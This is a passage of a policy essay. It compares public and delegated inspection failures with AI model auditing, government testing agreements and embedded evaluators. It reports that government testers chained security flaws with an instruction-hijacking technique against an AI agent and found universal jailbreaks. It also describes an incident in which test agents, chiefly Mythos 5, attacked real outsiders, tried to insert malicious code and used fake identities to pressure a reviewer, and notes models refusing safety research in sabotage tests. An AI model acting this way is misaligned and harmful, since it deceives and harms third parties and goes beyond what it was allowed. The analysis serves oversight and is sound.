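One way around this is to test auditors on a case where the overseer already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite David Rahman's theoretical proposal that an overseer randomly change the thing under inspection and see whether the inspector reports the change. They regard re-checks as a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varies by itself. For AI, an agency could have specialists plant a hidden fault in a copy of a model and give it to auditors along with real models. Auditors who repeatedly missed such faults would lose work.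 This would test auditors' effort and skill, but it would not prove that the real models were safe, because a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

The evidence on returning auditors favours rotation, but an AI auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know the client is costly. A public body could appoint a firm for three years, as Italy does, with no immediate second term, and require it to change some of its team each year. The firm would keep its knowledge of the developer, and each audit would include someone who had not audited that developer before.

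These tools can make a model safer only if the developer can't ignore the result. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those facing closure or the loss of their electricity. An AI developer has a comparable reason to act only if a bad audit can delay a release, lead to a fine or drive away customers.

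## Failures of delegated and of direct public inspection

Experiments can measure how a change in the rules affects auditors, but they rarely show how a whole inspection system breaks down. Official inquiries and court cases show this better, because investigators can read internal emails and question the people involved.

Four well-documented cases cover the main roles a government can take. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff certify much of the 737 MAX airliner. European authorities recognised a private certifier that approved breast implants from the French company PIP, which had filled them with industrial silicone. Enron, an American energy company, chose and paid Arthur Andersen to audit its accounts. US government inspectors checked offshore drilling themselves before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig.

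| Case | Who developed the rules | Who collected the evidence | Who judged it | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Aviation regulator | Mostly Boeing | Boeing staff acting for the regulator, then the regulator | Warnings didn't reach the regulator, which later misjudged the risk |
| PIP | EU legislators and standards bodies | PIP and its private certifier | The certifier | The certifier didn't check products or purchases |
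| Enron | Mostly private accounting bodies | Arthur Andersen | Arthur Andersen | The auditor gave way to its client |
| Deepwater Horizon | Government agency, using many industry standards | Oil companies and government inspectors | The agency | The rules had gaps and the inspectors lacked skills |

### Boeing staff acting for the regulator

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

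The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years. At Boeing, "authorised representatives" checked designs for the agency while remaining Boeing employees. Company staff were meant to handle the familiar, low-risk parts so that FAA engineers could examine anything new or critical to safety. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (almost nine-tenths) by November 2016. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

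The basic weakness of this system was that the FAA depended on Boeing to explain what was new. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their meeting notes that calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed with the plan. AI rules would have the same weakness if a developer could avoid a deeper audit by describing its model as routine.

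Other warnings stayed inside the company. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the problems that later caused the crashes, but didn't tell the FAA.

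The representatives had reason to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA also didn't require representatives to pass on everything important they learned, so some broke no rule by staying silent.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Stricter enforcement of the existing process would therefore have left much of the problem in place.

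Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong, because the FAA also made the wrong decision about alarming evidence it had judged directly. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) recounts that after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the existing design could cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. They expected 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, nearly 27 times the acceptable limit. The FAA decided that new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019, by which time Boeing should have fixed the software, but the second crash happened in March of that year.

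Boeing also interfered with tests that the FAA conducted itself, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation. These were simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, held while the agency was deciding whether the redesigned aircraft could fly again. The committee's Republican majority staff led the investigation, so criticism of the FAA came from both parties.

### What Congress changed after the crashes

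The U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Elias describes these changes:

- The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors may not harass or threaten these employees or give them other work that gets in the way.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including what they discover later, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
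- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the related safety assessments.
- FAA advisers must stay in contact with the company's representatives, and neither the company nor the agency may stop them from talking to each other.

These changes deal fairly directly with the warnings that never reached the FAA. Other parts of the law are weaker. For example, the FAA has to audit each company's certification unit only once every seven years, although it must also carry out regular inspections between audits.

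A special committee of aviation and safety experts set up by the transportation secretary found delegation appropriate and effective, and concluded that certifying the 737 MAX as a completely new design wouldn't have made it safer. But the committee wanted company representatives to be fully independent when they act for the FAA, and it wanted closer study of how design changes interact. Its conclusion is plausible as long as someone outside Boeing can understand the whole system. If nobody can, more forms and separate approvals won't help much.

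Two months after the law passed, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* that the inspector general still saw much work to do. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the watchdog's website still lists two as open. One concerns the rule for adding new technology to old aircraft designs, which was central to the MAX case. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board listed ineffective FAA oversight among the contributing factors. Because this was a manufacturing fault, it is little evidence about the new certification rules, but it shows that the agency still had trouble supervising Boeing.

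### A private certifier and the PIP implants

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check many medical devices before sale. National authorities decide which organisations are qualified, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one of them. The implant maker PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had used cheap industrial silicone in its implants. About 300,000 women had received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

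TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, the procedures the company said it followed to make safe implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During those years it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP could therefore show the auditors approved silicone and use something else the rest of the time.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed what PIP was buying. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or look through business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that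 a device might not meet the requirements.

That is a poor rule for catching fraud, because an auditor who doesn't look hard is unlikely to find the signs of a problem that would require a closer look. The design of the audit was partly at fault, as it was at Rana Plaza, where the auditor's code of conduct didn't cover the building's structure.

According to Palmer and Campbell (2017) in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the court also recognised that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. It left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages. A commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived the company, while German courts had rejected similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A certifier that is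 paid by the manufacturer and can't be sued by patients has little financial reason to be strict.

There is some evidence that a public inspector would have done better. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000, while TÜV Rheinland was certifying the company, and sent PIP a warning letter about how it made its saline implants. However, the FDA was looking at a different product and didn't uncover the silicone fraud, so the comparison is useful but not a fair test.

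In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter medical device law, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Experts from the European Commission and other member states also help national authorities assess the notified bodies. The stricter rules contributed to a shortage of notified bodies, and the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices until 2027 or 2028. A government that raises standards for private auditors has to plan for the possibility that fewer will qualify.

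For AI, the equivalent of a surprise visit would be an unannounced check that customers are getting the same model the auditor tested.

### Enron and the auditor of auditors

Enron used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its published accounts. Private bodies wrote most of the accounting and auditing standards, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, both collected the evidence and judged it. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

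Andersen had people who could see the problems in Enron's accounting. Carl Bass, a specialist in its professional standards group, objected to some of it, but Andersen removed him from work on the account in March 2001 after Enron complained about him. Enron collapsed that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

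The checks on Andersen were weak too. Large accounting firms reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a passing grade around the time Enron went bankrupt. Andersen might one day review Deloitte, so neither had much reason to be harsh. Public supervision was largely missing. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have examined Enron's annual reports itself, but Senate investigators found that it hadn't reviewed any after the one for 1997.

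In 2002, Congress replaced this system of mutual review with inspections by the PCAOB. The same law banned accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate after five years, and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, though the audited company still pays the auditor. The studies of foreign auditors suggest that PCAOB inspections improved audits, but nobody can say how much of the improvement since Enron is due to inspections rather than the other changes.

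Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. As with audit fees, a compulsory levy would be safer than funding the companies can withdraw.

### Government inspectors before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, wrote the safety rules for offshore drilling, approved drilling plans and sent its own inspectors to the rigs. Those inspectors had visited the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April and reported no violations.

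The MMS also leased out the seabed and collected royalties worth billions of dollars a year. Strict safety checks slowed the drilling that earned the government money, so the agency had a conflict of interest even though no private auditor was involved. President Obama's commission on the spill found that the pursuit of revenue had come at the expense of safety oversight.

The agency also had too few inspectors, about 55 for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and didn't train them well. Almost half of the inspectors who answered an Interior Department survey said they hadn't had enough training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. An inspector who relies on the company this way can check whether a form is complete but not whether the company's explanation makes sense.

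Before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test meant to show whether cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. MMS rules neither required this test nor explained how to do it. Four days before the explosion, the agency approved BP's plan to set a second cement plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, three times the usual maximum depth, on the same day BP asked. More frequent visits would have helped little if inspectors were still checking compliance with rules that left out the most dangerous steps.

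Some MMS staff were also too close to the industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found that employees at one Gulf office had accepted gifts such as hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. One inspector had negotiated for a job with a company while inspecting its platforms. These are clear signs of capture, but the missing rules and the lack of skill explain more of this accident.

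By October 2011, the Interior Department had split the agency into three bodies that separately handled leasing, revenue and safety. It also required offshore operators to have formal safety management programmes, and a 2013 rule put accredited outside auditors in charge of auditing those programmes. Like Congress, which had added public inspectors after private auditors failed at Enron, the department decided that one kind of auditor was not enough and added private auditors after public inspectors failed.

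### Expertise, conflicts and lost warnings

Delegating work can leave an agency less able to judge it. The House committee found that extensive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's oversight. The inspector general had warned as early as 2012 that the agency hadn't adequately trained its engineers for their new supervisory duties. In 2021, engineers in the office overseeing Boeing still had trouble finding time for both certification and supervision. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep more technical experts. An AI agency that only reads others' audit reports could lose its skills in the same way, and probably faster, because the models change every few months. It has good reason to keep doing some difficult tests itself, even if private firms could do them all.

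Having employees with the right knowledge isn't enough if managers can ignore them. FAA specialists objected to the design of the rudder cables on the Boeing 737 MAX and of the lightning protection on the Boeing 787, but their managers overruled them both times. Andersen did much the same to Bass, although it was a private firm rather than a government agency. If an AI agency's testers think a model is dangerous, they need a way to record their disagreement where senior officials and outside overseers will see it.

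Congress partly created the FAA's conflict of interest. A 2018 law required the agency to speed up certification, make full use of delegation, and measure its progress. After the crashes, Congress repealed those provisions and banned performance bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. Royalties created a similar conflict at the MMS. An AI agency that also had to promote its country's AI industry, or help launch models quickly, would have a reason to be lenient even if no developer paid it.

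In the Boeing and Enron cases, people close to the work knew something important that didn't reach those responsible for protecting the public in time. Replacing a private auditor with a public one wouldn't solve this unless the new auditor could speak to engineers directly and see early test results. A duty to report bad findings, with penalties for hiding them, might prevent more failures than another layer of review.

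### Whether public auditing is safer

These cases give only limited support to Stein and colleagues' view that critical audits need a public body or an auditor it appoints. PIP and Enron show the danger of letting a company choose its auditor when nobody checks the auditor's work properly. But Deepwater Horizon had, on paper, the most public arrangement of the four cases, and its MMS inspectors would have met the same test of independence, because BP neither chose nor paid them.

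We also can't tell from these cases how often each arrangement fails. People remember them because the consequences were terrible, and nobody holds an inquiry when an auditor finds a fault and the company fixes it. Anyone who looked only at the 737 MAX would greatly overestimate how often delegation leads to a crash. According to the House committee's figures, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death, while company employees often did more than 90% of the certification work. This record doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because good pilots, good maintenance and older aircraft designs also contributed to it.

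Inquiries are also biased by hindsight, because investigators know the outcome. A warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. The best comparison would have public and private auditors examine the same products, with a later check on what each had missed. The FDA's visit to PIP comes closest, and it slightly favours the public inspector.

After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators in China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They were also public bodies, but they had not issued the original certification and so had less reason to defend it. This is an argument for letting more than one authority examine a dangerous AI model and restrict its use, especially if the first authority helped to approve it.

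## Government bodies that test AI models themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test advanced AI models with their own staff. They work mostly under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse them access, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators can require access to what they inspect.

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for any public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

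The second gap has since narrowed. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the government test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Many of them were probably narrow because CAISI's budget is small.

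CAISI also oversees Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group of specialists from several agencies. The group focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

Voluntary access can still be extensive. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes giving British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models that don't refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Ordinary customers get none of this. But OpenAI chose what to share, and a developer with something to hide could share less.

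### Flaws that developers fixed

The same OpenAI document has one of the best examples of a government test that made a product safer. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's other defences would have stopped an attacker from exploiting these flaws alone, but CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for making an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

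The British testers tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes and retraining some of its filters. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

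The testers found problems that well-paid company staff had missed, which is good evidence of their competence. But these examples may not represent the testers' whole record, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and both the companies and the governments benefit from showing that cooperation works. A warning that a developer ignored might never become public. Neither company mentioned postponing a launch because of these findings.

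The AI Security Institute reported that by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had examined. The search took experts about ten minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Safeguards had clearly improved, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to government testing.

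Some tests are inconclusive. British researchers tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants in an AI company setting. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the research, which left less behaviour to judge. Results are also harder to interpret when models identify a task as a possible test.

### Tests by more than one country

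The British and American AI safety institutes published their first joint test results in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published results on OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests before each model's release and shared its findings with the other. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the institutes also tried to break Claude's safeguards.

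In the American cyber test of o1, the model solved 45% of 40 public hacking puzzles, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. The report on Claude appeared about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the report on o1 appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released it, so customers, unlike the developers, could not use the findings before launch.

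A joint test lets each government check its methods against the other's. The British team had private tasks that the American team hadn't written, so the two were less likely to miss the same things. But both depended on the same developer for access, and adding a second team doesn't help if the company withholds a more dangerous model from both.

Larger groups of countries have mostly worked on testing methods. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot test of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. In 2025, a wider group of governments tested AI agents in several languages. These exercises help governments learn how much a score depends on how a team runs the test, which they need to know before they can readily accept each other's results. The exercises didn't decide whether any product could go on sale.

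A government doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test a model with downloadable weights. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. This is a serious safety finding, and other laboratories can check it because the weights are public. But the Commerce Department announced it as proof of American superiority. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but it belonged to a department that wanted American companies to win. The offshore drilling agency had a similar conflict of interest before Deepwater Horizon.

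### The American order of June 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a process for models with advanced cyber abilities:

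1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, determines which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
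4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, everyone else could wait longer.

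Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (permission before release). The Congressional Research Service warns that important models could escape review if a major developer declines to take part or the government defines covered models too narrowly. The order's threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify on that basis alone. CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

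The NSA is a sensible choice for its expertise, since few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But a common worry about public auditors applies here too, because an intelligence service may want to exploit what it learns. The order calls for protections on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, but outsiders can't see how well these work.

### From voluntary review to approval

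Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that the government had imposed export controls on two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the US from using the models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply, days after unveiling them.

*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust, for the controls. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

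On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. At first, only the roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved could use it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the company didn't think the model crossed OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step but didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

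The same day, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos, stayed offline until the government relaxed the controls on 30 June. This sequence looks arbitrary without published criteria, although there may have been a good reason to clear the stronger model first, since defenders could use it to find flaws in their own systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which isn't a standard another developer could prepare for.

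The three kinds of government involvement rest on different authority and can have very different consequences for a developer:

| | CAISI's tests | Executive Order 14409 | The June restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary framework under a presidential order | Export controls on Anthropic; a request to OpenAI |
| Who decides | The developer decides how to respond to findings | The NSA director decides which models are covered | The Commerce Department for Anthropic; the administration for OpenAI's customers |
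| Subject | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others | Cyber abilities | Mainly cyber risks |
| Possible result | Fixes to the model or its safeguards | Up to 30 days of government access, then release to trusted partners | Models offline, or open only to approved customers |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That fairly describes what happened in June, but the law doesn't require such approval. Although a developer may decline to take part under the order, a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to agree to whatever the government asks. The order bars reading the section as a licensing scheme, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department can still use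 export controls.

The June cases are also few, and they concern models with unusual cyber abilities. They show that the administration can hold back a model and has done so, but not that every new model needs its permission.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote one of the competing AI bills, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the industry believed there was a factual basis for the action against Fable. The government may have had better evidence than the public has seen. Politics may also have influenced the decision, since some of Trump's allies had publicly blamed Anthropic and its chief executive for the need for more scrutiny.

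### What the government keeps secret

The White House met the order's 1 August deadline for the testing framework, but the administration classified the benchmarks and thresholds. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration left the framework itself unclassified but didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than the public did.

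Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House still hadn't released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Soon afterwards, the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

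Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The questions in a cyberattack test could help attackers, and a developer could train its model on them. Hiding the threshold is also defensible, because a developer might adjust a model to score just below it, much as the auditors in Gujarat reported many readings just under the pollution limit. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because attackers would gain little from knowing who reviews the results, how long a review may take or how a developer can object.

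The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps sensitive details of a plant's defences confidential but publishes the procedure its inspectors follow. This lets a plant's owner prepare and lets critics point out something the inspectors should be checking. A company seeking clearance for an AI model can't prepare without inside information, and the public has no way to point out gaps in the testing. The executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to demand equal treatment.

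According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The same office controls how the test is developed and how the evidence is judged, and no outsider checks for mistakes. The criteria for choosing trusted partners also aren't public, even though early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot of money to a company.

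The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, staff with relevant skills and contracts with the department. They don't depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

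Under this proposal, the assessor would be a publicly appointed auditor and would probably catch technical errors that the NSA had missed. I would expect it to be less effective as a check on political pressure, because the assessors would get their contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The federation's other proposal, to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, is easier to carry out and would reveal nothing dangerous.

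Collecting this much sensitive information in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. Stein and colleagues count the safe handling of secrets among government's strengths, but this depends on the agency's defences.

### When a public test can harm outsiders

In July 2026, a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) put outsiders at risk. AISI was comparing two practice networks on which AI agents try to solve hacking challenges, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

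In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes. The reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

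Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own October assessment. But AISI had chosen the conditions, and the people the agents targeted had never agreed to take part. This raises the question of what a public tester owes them.

Before a test starts, a government body should limit what the agents can reach. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and it could have let agents download tools from a list of approved sites while blocking them from posting anything. Such limits make a test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker has the whole internet, but testers should normally accept that if the alternative is putting strangers at risk.

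Telling the model to behave isn't an adequate substitute. The AI Security Institute (AISI) hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, for which it replayed the scenario with Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

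The tester also has to make sure its tasks work. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. This probably encouraged the bad behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

People or software should then monitor the test as it runs. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then some agents had been active for up to three days. One had left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI might have taken even longer to notice if an agent had used an ordinary connection throughout. It is now adding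 monitoring that can block such actions immediately.

People affected by a test need to hear about it quickly so they can check their systems. AISI told GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, before publishing its account. It worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users, and it also contacted the other affected parties.

American officials have demanded similar behaviour from companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's new AI task force told developers to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately. This followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Governments should hold their own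 testers to at least the same standard, because a public body that hides its accidents can't credibly punish a company for doing so.

AISI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering account, including its admission that sometimes only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome, but it was still investigating itself. It planned an outside review by METR but had yet to settle what the review would cover. METR has the right expertise, but AISI picked its own reviewer, and the same arrangement makes people distrust audits of private companies. A permanent overseer with access to the test records, like the inspector general who audits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would be more independent. It could also decide in advance which tests are too risky to run on the open internet and who would compensate the victims if one went wrong.

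## Private auditors working inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Until then, private testers had mostly worked from outside, with a few weeks' access to a model or a set of documents. "Embedded" evaluators work in the company's offices and use its computers. No law entitles them to be there, although leading companies have since promised the White House to use outside auditors.

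METR has gone furthest into this role. It had earlier said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. But by November 2026, it had staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess models at OpenAI.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Such sharing may be more useful than access to any particular file, because outsiders can only request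 documents they know about.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

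Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made this objection a month before Anthropic published the terms, and added that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

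METR's funding is more independent of AI companies than its social ties are. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but that it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. Britain's AI Security Institute is a donor, so METR will be reviewing one of its funders if it examines the institute's July 2026 testing accident as planned.

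### OpenAI's narrower agreements

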